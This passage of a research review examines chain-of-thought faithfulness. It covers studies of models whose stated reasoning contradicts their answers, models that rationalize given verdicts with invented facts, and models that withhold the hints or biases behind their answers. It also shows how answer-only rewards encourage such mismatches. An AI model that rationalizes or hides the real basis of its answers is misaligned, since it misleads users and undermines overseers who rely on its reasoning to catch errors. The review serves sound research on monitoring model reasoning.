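The most direct evidence on contradictions is still Wang and colleagues' comparison, in which a chain of thought made contradictions rarer in the strongest models' replies but more common in the smallest model's. So reasoning first often helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will use its reasoning. According to *CLARity* (2025), a model answering multiple-choice questions may rule out every option and then choose one, find several options plausible and select only some, or settle on one option and answer with another.

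### When a model doesn't write in order

A diffusion model can settle a later part of its text before an earlier one. Devasier gave one such model, LLaDA-8B, 500 real-world claims with evidence and had it answer "True" or "False" with a short justification. Its accuracy was 89.0% when prompted to give the justification first and 86.2% when prompted to give the verdict first. In both cases, it settled the verdict within the first few steps, before the justification was complete.

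This is possible because, at each step, LLaDA predicts every token that is still blank and fills in the one it predicts with the highest probability. The verdict has only two likely values and the evidence is already in the prompt, so LLaDA can give "False" a high probability before the justification is filled in. It can then fill in the verdict early even if the verdict belongs at the end.

LLaDA took longer to settle on harder answers when it could fill in the blanks in any order. Yu and colleagues gave it puzzles in which it had to find numbers in a text, put them into a formula, and print the answer first. On average, it filled in the answer after about 10 of its 256 steps for X + Y + Z and after about 203 for (X − Y × Z) × W. When the researchers made it write from left to right, it filled in both answers within about 13 steps. Waiting didn't always help, since LLaDA got only one of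 the hardest puzzles right.

Devasier then tested whether LLaDA would do better if the verdict stayed blank until the model had filled in a set share of the justification.

| Share of the justification written before the verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2% |
| 25% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 79.2% |
| 75% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 71.9% |

LLaDA often favored the correct verdict early on, then switched to the wrong one as mistakes accumulated in the justification. A program that always answered "False" would have about matched the last score, because Devasier's separate figures for true and false claims imply that about 71% of the claims were false.

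However, the justification was only about 48 tokens long, which left little room for careful reasoning. The result shows that delaying a verdict can do harm if the model writes bad reasons first, but not that longer or better reasoning would do the same.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, got the opposite result with arithmetic. They gave diffusion models 640 word problems with four possible answers and kept the answer blank until about halfway through generation. Accuracy rose from 86.7% to 90.0% for LLaDA-8B and from 55.3% to 69.7% for Dream-7B. As a control, they delayed one token of the reasoning for the same period, which barely helped either model, so the benefit came from delaying the answer itself. The results probably differ largely because arithmetic answers depend on intermediate results, whereas the claims in Devasier's test came with their evidence.

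Diffusion models can settle on an answer before most of their reasoning, even when asked to reason step by step. On 1,069 arithmetic questions, this happened in 15.9% of replies when the prompt simply allowed reasoning, and in 24.5% when "Let's think step by step" was added. Accuracy fell from 76.9% to 74.3%. A prompt that puts the reasoning first in the text therefore doesn't necessarily make a diffusion model settle the reasoning before the answer.

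### Forcing a wrong verdict

Devasier also kept the wrong verdict in place and had LLaDA fill in the justification around it. A second model judged that the justification contradicted the verdict and supported the right answer in 44% of cases. In the other 56%, the justification defended the wrong verdict, usually with faulty logic (37% of all cases) or invented facts (13%). Cox and colleagues' steering had produced the same two kinds of reply.

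Such tests call for caution because, as *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out, justifying an answer the model was given differs from explaining one it produced. LLaDA was given these verdicts, so the 56% doesn't measure how often it rationalizes its own mistakes.

When Devasier gave LLaDA these justifications and left the verdict blank, its accuracy was 57.3%. With justifications written by people, it was 97.1%. The verdict therefore depends on the justification when LLaDA is given the justification first. The verdict may depend on the justification much less in normal use, when the verdict is fixed before LLaDA generates most of the justification.

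### How rewarding the answer can separate it from the reasoning

Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer and the format, training doesn't reward the model for reasoning that agrees with its answer.

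Xiao, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Escape the Language Prior*, use a reward that also includes consistency. It was designed for a model that answers questions about sound, but the formula works for any question. Without the consistency term, the reward would be

r = 2·r_acc + r_format

and with it, the reward is

r = 2·r_acc + r_format + r_cons

Here r_acc is the reward for a correct answer, r_format for following the required layout, and r_cons for reasoning that doesn't contradict itself or the answer. Suppose each is either 1 or 0, and a model writes four replies about whether every number divisible by 2 is divisible by 4. The correct answer is "false", and all four replies follow the layout.

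| Reasoning | Final answer | Reward without consistency | Reward with consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 is a counterexample, so the statement is false | False | 3 | 4 |
| Even numbers are multiples of 4, so the statement is true | False | 3 | 3 |
| Even numbers are multiples of 4, so the statement is true | True | 1 | 2 |
| 6 is a counterexample, so the statement is false | True | 1 | 1 |

Without the consistency term, the second reply gets full reward even though its reasoning leads to the opposite answer. The third reply has the same bad reasoning but gives the answer it leads to, and gets only 1. So when a model's reasoning is wrong, the model gets more reward by ignoring it, if it can guess or recall the right answer.

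A common training method compares each reply's reward with the average for the group. Adding the consistency term raises that average from 2 to 2.5, so the second reply is only half a point above average instead of 1 point. Training would still encourage this contradictory reply, but less strongly.

A model is especially likely to get the right answer by luck when there are few options. *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (2025) points out that bad reasoning may still lead to the right choice on multiple-choice questions. On a true-or-false question, a random guess is right half the time. Lucky answers also occur when the answer is open-ended. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a model can lose track of a program's variables but still guess its return value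 correctly and get full reward for the answer.

*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) trained models to answer questions about images, with a reward that depended only on the outcome. The share of replies in which the reasoning disagreed with the answer rose from 6% after 60 training steps to 19% after 140.

### Does rewarding better reasoning reduce the mismatch?

In *AutoRubric*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about images and measured both accuracy and agreement. In one example, a model was asked for the number of rhombuses in a telescopic door. Its reasoning arrived at 11, but it then wrote that the number "should be 20" and gave 20, the correct answer, without explaining the change.

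Their method doesn't reward agreement directly. For each training question, they have a model write eight solutions and keep the ones with the right answer. If there are more than three, another model lists the steps they have in common. During training, a reply earns part of its reward for the share of these steps that it includes:

r = λ·r_ans + (1 − λ)·(steps included / steps listed)

Here r_ans is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ sets how much the answer counts. A judge model afterwards measures agreement by checking whether the reasoning leads to the answer given, without seeing the correct answer. The table shows percentages averaged over five benchmarks.

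| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers that match the reasoning | Correct answers that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 49.04 | 45.24 | 3.80 |
| Reward for the answer only | 53.75 | 47.06 | 6.69 |
| Answer reward plus a general judge | 53.11 | 49.43 | 3.68 |
| Answer reward plus listed steps | 55.26 | 53.24 | 2.02 |

Rewarding only the answer made the model more accurate, but it also increased the share of correct answers that didn't match the reasoning. Rewarding the listed steps reduced that share to 2.02% and gave the best accuracy. This is good evidence that the choice of reward affects the mismatch. However, a mistake that appears in several successful solutions could end up on the list of steps to reward.

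Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, include agreement in the reward itself. A judge model gives the reasoning a 0 or 1 for each of three things: sound logic (d₁), factual support (d₂) and whether the answer follows from the reasoning (d₃). The full reward is

r = 0.9·(r_judge · (d₁ + d₂ + d₃)/3 · r_answer) + 0.1·r_format

where r_judge is 1 if the model correctly decided whether the question needed detailed reasoning. A reply that fails only the agreement check gets 0.7 instead of 1. A wrong answer gets at most 0.1, however well it follows from the reasoning.

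Adding the three checks to a reward for the answer raised accuracy by 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points on four benchmarks. Shu and colleagues show the change in agreement only in a graph. They describe agreement as nearly perfect with the checks, while without them the reasoning and the answer disagreed more often late in training. Because they added all three checks together, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from agreement. Raising the weight of the agreement check from a third to a half changed accuracy by no more than 0.4 points on any of three benchmarks.

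Other methods have had mixed results. *Prioritizing the Best* compares several rewards and finds that ranking a group of replies against one another improved both accuracy and agreement. Using a separate model to score each step did little to reduce the mismatch.

These rates aren't directly comparable, partly because researchers define disagreement differently. *CORA* (2026), for example, also counts reasoning that doesn't contradict the answer but gives no real evidence for it. Most of these systems answer questions about images, video or sound, where a model may describe the input badly but still choose the right answer. The same training could have a larger or smaller effect on true-or-false questions in text.

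### When the displayed explanation differs from the private reasoning

A reasoning model's private reasoning may agree with its answer but differ from the explanation it shows the user. Suppose a model privately writes, "I'm not sure, so I'll guess false," and then tells the user, "False, because 6 is divisible by 2 but not by 4." The answer is correct and the justification is sound, but the user can't tell that the model was guessing.

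Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, looked for gaps of this kind in small open models based on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. They distinguish three cases:

- Self-disagreement: the private reasoning reaches one answer, but the model gives another.
- Post-hoc rationalization: both reach the same answer, but the displayed explanation doesn't fit the private reasoning.
- Withholding: the model doesn't mention something in the prompt that changed its answer, such as a hint.

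In their example of rationalization, a model's result isn't among the options, and its private reasoning attributes this to a possible typing error or miscalculation. Its reply to the user is that option A is correct "based on the provided information". This differs from the usual use of "post-hoc rationalization" because the answer need not have come before the private reasoning.

The two smallest models contradicted their own private reasoning in more than 30% of cases. But Yang and colleagues examined only cases where changing the prompt had changed the model's answer, so the rate for ordinary questions could be much lower.

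Asking for shorter replies seemed to widen the gap. When the prompt set a length limit, private reasoning fell from 78% to 33% of Qwen3-8B's text, and from 83% to 37% of Qwen3-4B's. Both models also became less likely to mention what had influenced their answers. Yang and colleagues worry that this makes models harder to supervise. The models weren't necessarily hiding anything, though, because a shorter text leaves out more in general.

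Rewarding agreement won't necessarily remove the mismatch. *CORA* compares the private reasoning with the final answer, so a model could score well and still give the user an invented explanation.

### Could training for agreement produce better rationalizations?

A model can satisfy a consistency reward either by deriving its answer from its reasoning or by settling on an answer first and writing reasoning to match. The finished text may be the same in both cases, and a judge who sees only the text would then have to give both the same score.

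Training for agreement might make wrong verdicts harder to notice. In Devasier's test with forced verdicts, a careful reader could see the error when LLaDA's justification contradicted the wrong verdict, but lost that warning when the justification defended it. A consistency reward would favor justifications that defend the verdict. In the divisibility example, the wrong answer backed by a false reason earned 2 points, while the wrong answer followed by a real counterexample earned only 1. Devasier didn't train LLaDA with such a reward, so this effect is a prediction.

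The checker in Xiao and colleagues' system also has no access to the recording. Xiao and colleagues found that their audio model paid less attention to the recording as its reasoning grew longer and relied on its own text instead. A consistency check can't detect this, because a made-up description of a sound can agree with the answer. They use a separate part of their training method to keep the model's attention on the recording.

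There is some evidence that training a model's reasoning and answer to agree improves more than the wording. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a model's finished reasoning, shuffles the answer options and has the model choose again. A model that had only learned to write "B" after any reasoning would fail this test. The method improved agreement and raised average accuracy by 2.2 points on video questions and 1.5 points on mathematics questions with images, compared with rewarding only the outcome.

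Shuffling the reasoning doesn't rule out rationalization. If the reasoning ends with "so the statement is false", the model can find "false" wherever it appears in the shuffled list, even if it chose that answer before writing the reasoning. The test shows that the model can read its conclusion from the reasoning, but not how it originally reached that conclusion.

The same doubt applies to the training that Liang and colleagues used, which relied on explanations written to fit answers already known to be correct. On sentences that conflicted with the picture, the share of Qwen's answers that stayed the same in both orders rose from 58.1% to 93.5%. They treat this stability as a sign that the explanations are faithful, but a model that settled every answer before writing its explanation would also be stable.

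## What the written reasons show about how the answer was reached

Anyone who reads "False, because 6 is divisible by 2 but not by 4" will probably assume that the model thought of 6 and answered "false" for that reason. This is an inference: the model wrote these reasons, so these reasons produced the verdict. It holds only if three things are true:

1. The reasons support the verdict.
2. The verdict depended on the reasons, so different reasons could have led to a different verdict.
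3. The reasons don't leave out anything else that strongly influenced the verdict.

A reader can check for support by covering the verdict. Checking for dependence or for missing influences takes an experiment.

When a model gives its answer before its reasons, the written reasons can't have produced the answer. They may still describe how the model reached it, but such descriptions can be wrong, as Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was. Written reasons are more likely to show how the model reached its answer when they come first, as they do in most of the experiments.

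### Asking the same question both ways

Readers can't tell from a justification alone what it leaves out. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden influences on models' answers by asking pairs of opposite questions, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" If X and Y differ in size, the correct answer is "yes" to one question and "no" to the other.

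They built 4,834 pairs, or 9,668 questions, about such things as the lengths of books, the release dates of films and the positions of places, mostly obscure ones. Each model had to think step by step before answering and gave ten responses to each question. The researchers call a pair unfaithful if it meets three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differs by at least 50 percentage points.
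- Across all questions of the same kind, such as whether one book is shorter than another, the share of "yes" answers is at least 5 points away from 50%.
- The question with the lower accuracy is the one whose correct answer goes against that general lean.

The accuracy gap distinguishes bias from ignorance. A model that has the facts backwards gets both questions wrong, and a model that guesses gets each right about half the time. A gap appears when the model tends to give both questions the same verdict. With ten responses to each question, a 50-point gap means at least 15 of the 20 verdicts are the same.

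Coin flips would produce such a gap in about 4% of pairs, so the condition on the whole group matters too. A group can contain 100 pairs, or 2,000 responses. Over that many coin flips, the share of "yes" would almost never be at least 5 percentage points from 50%.

### The river and the salt flat

In one pair, the researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro. The model reasoned that the river is in India, in the Northern Hemisphere, and the salt flat is in Argentina, in the Southern Hemisphere, so the river can't be south of the salt flat. It correctly answered "no".

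The same facts and rule give "yes" when the question is whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. But the model now argued that the two places are on different continents and too far apart for "south of" to mean anything, and answered "no" again.

The model answered "no" in 198 of 200 responses to the first question and 126 of 200 responses to the second. Its accuracy was therefore 99% on the first and at most 37% on the second, a gap of at least 62 percentage points.

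Neither reply contradicts itself. The first contains a good argument. The second relies on a strange rule, but "no" does follow from it. The two verdicts would be compatible if the model always refused to compare places on different continents. Only someone who sees both replies can tell that the model compared latitudes when that led to "no" and rejected the comparison when it would have led to "yes". The cause of the switch does not appear in either justification.

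In another pair of questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro had to say which of two California zip codes was farther west. Some responses to one question relied on the rule that zip codes rise from west to east, some responses to the reversed question relied on the opposite rule, and both rules led to "yes".

### How often models did this

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
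| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base model) | 3.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
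| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 0.04% |

The two lowest rates represent two and seven pairs. The newest models in the table date from the first half of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning had a higher rate than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although their accuracy was similar, so rates didn't fall with every new model.

Claude's rate was 0.04% partly because it often declined to answer. With the small reasoning budget, it gave at least one response without a clear verdict on 27.1% of the questions, compared with 6.5% with the large budget. Arcuschin and colleagues read the responses and found that, when Claude reasoned for longer, it sometimes invented grounds for a "yes" or "no" where it had previously said it lacked the information.

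Ambiguous questions could also account for some of the low unfaithfulness rates, though not for GPT-4o-mini's. One of the researchers checked 300 pairs that had passed their filter and judged about 2% of them ambiguous, which is higher than the unfaithfulness rate of nine of the 16 entries in the table. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the large budget usually said that the city of Mérida has a smaller area than Pavlohrad, and also that Pavlohrad has a smaller area than Mérida. But sources give Mérida's area as either 27 or 59 square kilometres, depending on where they draw the boundary.

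The order of the names may also affect which facts a model recalls. If a model recalls one release date for a film in the first question and another in the second, its reasons may have produced both verdicts, even though one set of reasons is false, and the contradiction would come from faulty memory rather than rationalization.

Recall can't explain cases like the river and the salt flat, where the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed. Among models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, a median of 18% of those pairs were cases of this kind, while in a median of 52% only the facts changed. Arcuschin and colleagues think these changes are too systematic to be accidents of memory, and they could partly predict one model's lean towards "yes" or "no" from its internal state before it began to reason. They acknowledge that they haven't established what causes what.

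### Cutting the reasoning short

Reversed questions can reveal an influence that the written reasons leave out, but they don't directly test whether a verdict depends on the reasons written before it. The usual tests for that come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, in which Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave multiple-choice questions to a 175-billion-parameter model. In one test, they cut the model's reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer. In another, they replaced a sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue.

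One question said that 30% of a population own a TV and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning. The model continued to a result of 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. (They describe this as the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer.)

An answer can depend on reasoning that doesn't support it. The mistake planted in the reasoning changed the answer, so the answer depended on the reasoning. But the new answer, 4.67%, doesn't follow from that reasoning, which arrives at 6%.

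The table shows how often answers changed in some of the tests. A score of 0 means the answer never changed, wherever in the reasoning the researchers interfered, and a score of 1 means it always changed.

| Questions | Reasoning cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
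| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Without its written reasoning, the model changed its answer on more than 60% of the algebra problems but fewer than 10% of the easy science questions. On seven of the eight sets of questions, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did, probably because the larger model could answer more of the questions without writing out its reasoning.

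An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model didn't use its reasons. Someone who adds 7 and 5 on paper would get the same result without the paper, but the written sum may still show how they did it. Lanham and colleagues similarly say that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that other reasoning can be unfaithful.

They also tested whether the benefit of a chain of thought came from something other than its content. Replacing it with a row of dots, which gives the model extra tokens but no reasons, didn't improve accuracy. Accuracy barely changed when another model reworded the reasoning, which suggests that the exact wording didn't carry a hidden code. So this model benefited mostly from the meaning of the text. The dots result may not apply to newer models, since Greenblatt found that counting to 100 before answering helped Claude Opus 4.5 with arithmetic.

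### Planting an argument for the wrong answer

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, combined a test for dependence with a test for consistency and applied both to 12 open reasoning models. For each of 7,186 problems, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers put this argument at the start of the model's private reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They call the model faithful on a problem if

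χ(o) · χ(o′) · κ(o, o′) = 1

Here o is the model's normal output and o′ is its output after the planted argument. χ is 1 if the reasoning, explanation and answer all support the same position, or if the model points out what was wrong before changing position. κ is 1 if the planted argument changed the position of either the model's reasoning or its answer. The researchers counted only problems where the planted argument opposed the model's normal reasoning.

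Suppose a model normally says that our divisibility statement is false because of 6, and the planted argument says that it is true because even numbers are multiples of 4. These are some of the possible results:

| What the model writes next | Final answer | Consistent | Changed by the argument | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So the statement is true." | True | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "So the statement is true." | False | No | Yes | No |
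| "The statement is false." | False | No | No | No |
| "That is wrong, since 6 isn't a multiple of 4." | False | Yes | No | No |

Under the formula, a model passes only if it accepts the bad argument. A model that openly explains the mistake and returns to its original answer fails, because the planted argument hasn't changed its answer.

Han and colleagues found that 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. Most of these failures were inconsistencies that appeared after the researchers had planted an argument. Inconsistency was comparatively rare in the models' normal outputs, so the 49.7% figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary explanations are false. The table gives the percentage of outputs that counted as faithful.

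| Model | Code | Mathematics | Legal decisions | All seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 47.9 | 89.9 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 27.9 | 31.3 | 80.5 | 56.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.0 | 16.1 | 39.6 | 27.5 |
| Magistral Small | 12.3 | 7.0 | 45.4 | 26.1 |
| Average of 12 models | 24.2 | 28.1 | 70.2 | 50.3 |

Scores were lowest in code and mathematics. Han and colleagues suggest that models in these fields have to correct an error to reach a workable answer and often do so without mentioning it, while a legal question leaves room to argue either way. A user would usually prefer the corrected answer, but when the correction goes unmentioned, anyone who reads the reasoning will see an argument for one answer followed by a different answer.

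Reinforcement learning lowered the score in both model families where the researchers could isolate its effect, from 60.1% to 46.3% in one and from 61.4% to 50.9% in the other. This fits the earlier finding that rewarding only the answer can separate the answer from the reasoning. But the training may also teach models to recover from bad arguments, and doing so often lowers their score on this test.

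### Contradiction and agreement as evidence

If a model's reasons refute its verdict, the verdict can't have come from following those reasons correctly. Something else must have affected it, perhaps an answer chosen before the reasons were written, a bias towards "yes" or an error in the last few words. The contradiction doesn't show which, and as the TV question illustrates, it doesn't show that the reasons had no effect.

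Agreement between the reasons and the verdict is much weaker evidence than a contradiction, because a model that rationalizes will usually write reasons that fit. Suppose reasons agree with the verdict 99% of the time when they led to it and 95% of the time when they didn't. If a reader starts out 50% confident that the reasons led to the verdict, that confidence should rise only to 51% after seeing agreement, but fall to 17% after seeing a contradiction. The 95% is made up, but contradictions are rare in the replies of strong models, so the true figure is probably high for them.

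A correct verdict doesn't show that the stated reasons produced it. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a Putnam competition problem that asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. The only answer is n = 1. For n = 2, the model tried a = 1 and b = 2, found no suitable c, and then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. One failed attempt doesn't rule them out, so the model must have reached its correct answer some other way, such as by guessing. In a separate conversation, the same model judged this step invalid.

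In *LogicTrack*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a program to test whether each step in models' reasoning follows logically. On one set of logic puzzles, Gemini 2.5 got 99% of the answers right, but 64% of its steps failed the check. Some of those steps may have been sound, because a step also fails if the program can't decide it or if it is mistranslated into formal logic.

The tests with dots and reworded text suggest that the content of the written reasoning mattered, at least for the 2023 model, and Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on competition problems when it could reason first. In such cases the reasoning very likely contributed to the answers, although some of its sentences may not have. The earlier findings therefore don't justify assuming that written reasoning never affects the answer.

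The low rates on reversed questions also count against general scepticism, but less strongly. They show that the better models seldom leaned towards "yes" or "no" strongly enough to override the facts, but a model that recalled every answer correctly and then made up an argument for it would also score a perfect 0%. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore treat passing their test as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They recommend using a chain of thought to identify unreliable answers, not to certify good ones.

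### Do justifications help people catch wrong verdicts?

People seem to find tidier explanations more convincing as accounts of a model's thinking. In an experiment by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*), people saw DeepSeek R1's answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. Some also saw R1's chain of thought, and others saw an argument for the answer that a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards. In 56.5% of cases, people said the chain of thought helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 83% for V3's argument.

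Each group had 25 participants, who had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each participant judged eight answers, half of which were wrong, and earned a bonus for judging correctly.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
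| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures only partly support this. The chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Among people who saw only the answer, 47.3% of the answers they accepted were wrong, the highest share of any group. People were least likely to accept wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against, but each percentage rests on only about 100 judgments, so a difference of seven percentage points could be due to chance.

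Justifications helped more in an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. According to *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw a model's explanations answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only its predictions. The model alone scored 60%. When the model was wrong, people who saw explanations were the most likely to answer correctly, but they did so less than half the time.

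Readers who can check an answer themselves may gain nothing from a written justification. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition mathematics problems. The students judged correctly 83.6% of the time without a justification and 80.9% with one, a difference of only about four judgments. The researchers then used language models as judges to compare justifications from seven models. The more accurate models' justifications tended to be less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because those models' wrong answers were harder to detect.

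People spot some kinds of errors in a justification better than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one picture, a moral question about it, and a model's reasoning and verdict, then asked whether the reasoning contained an error. The researchers had planted most of the errors.

| Reasoning | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Contained a contradiction | 69.0% |
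| Contained an invented detail | 66.3% |
| Left out an important step | 39.4% |
| No planted error | 15.5% |

Nearly a third of readers missed a contradiction even though they had been asked to look for errors. Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice and also the most common fault in six models' unaltered reasoning. Confident wording lowered detection from 47% to 40.5% across all the examples. People who missed a planted error trusted the model about as much as people who had read sound reasoning.

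Giving people the evidence may matter more than giving them a justification. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 208 people saw an AI system's "true" or "false" verdict on a factual claim and could open the two documents behind it. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Those who read a justification used 39.5% of the wrong verdicts. A comparison group, which saw only the verdict restated and how certain the system was, used 35.5%. The type of explanation had no statistically significant effect on how often people used the verdicts.

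Reading a justification made participants check less. Only 57% of those who read one opened both documents for every claim, compared with 83% of the comparison group.
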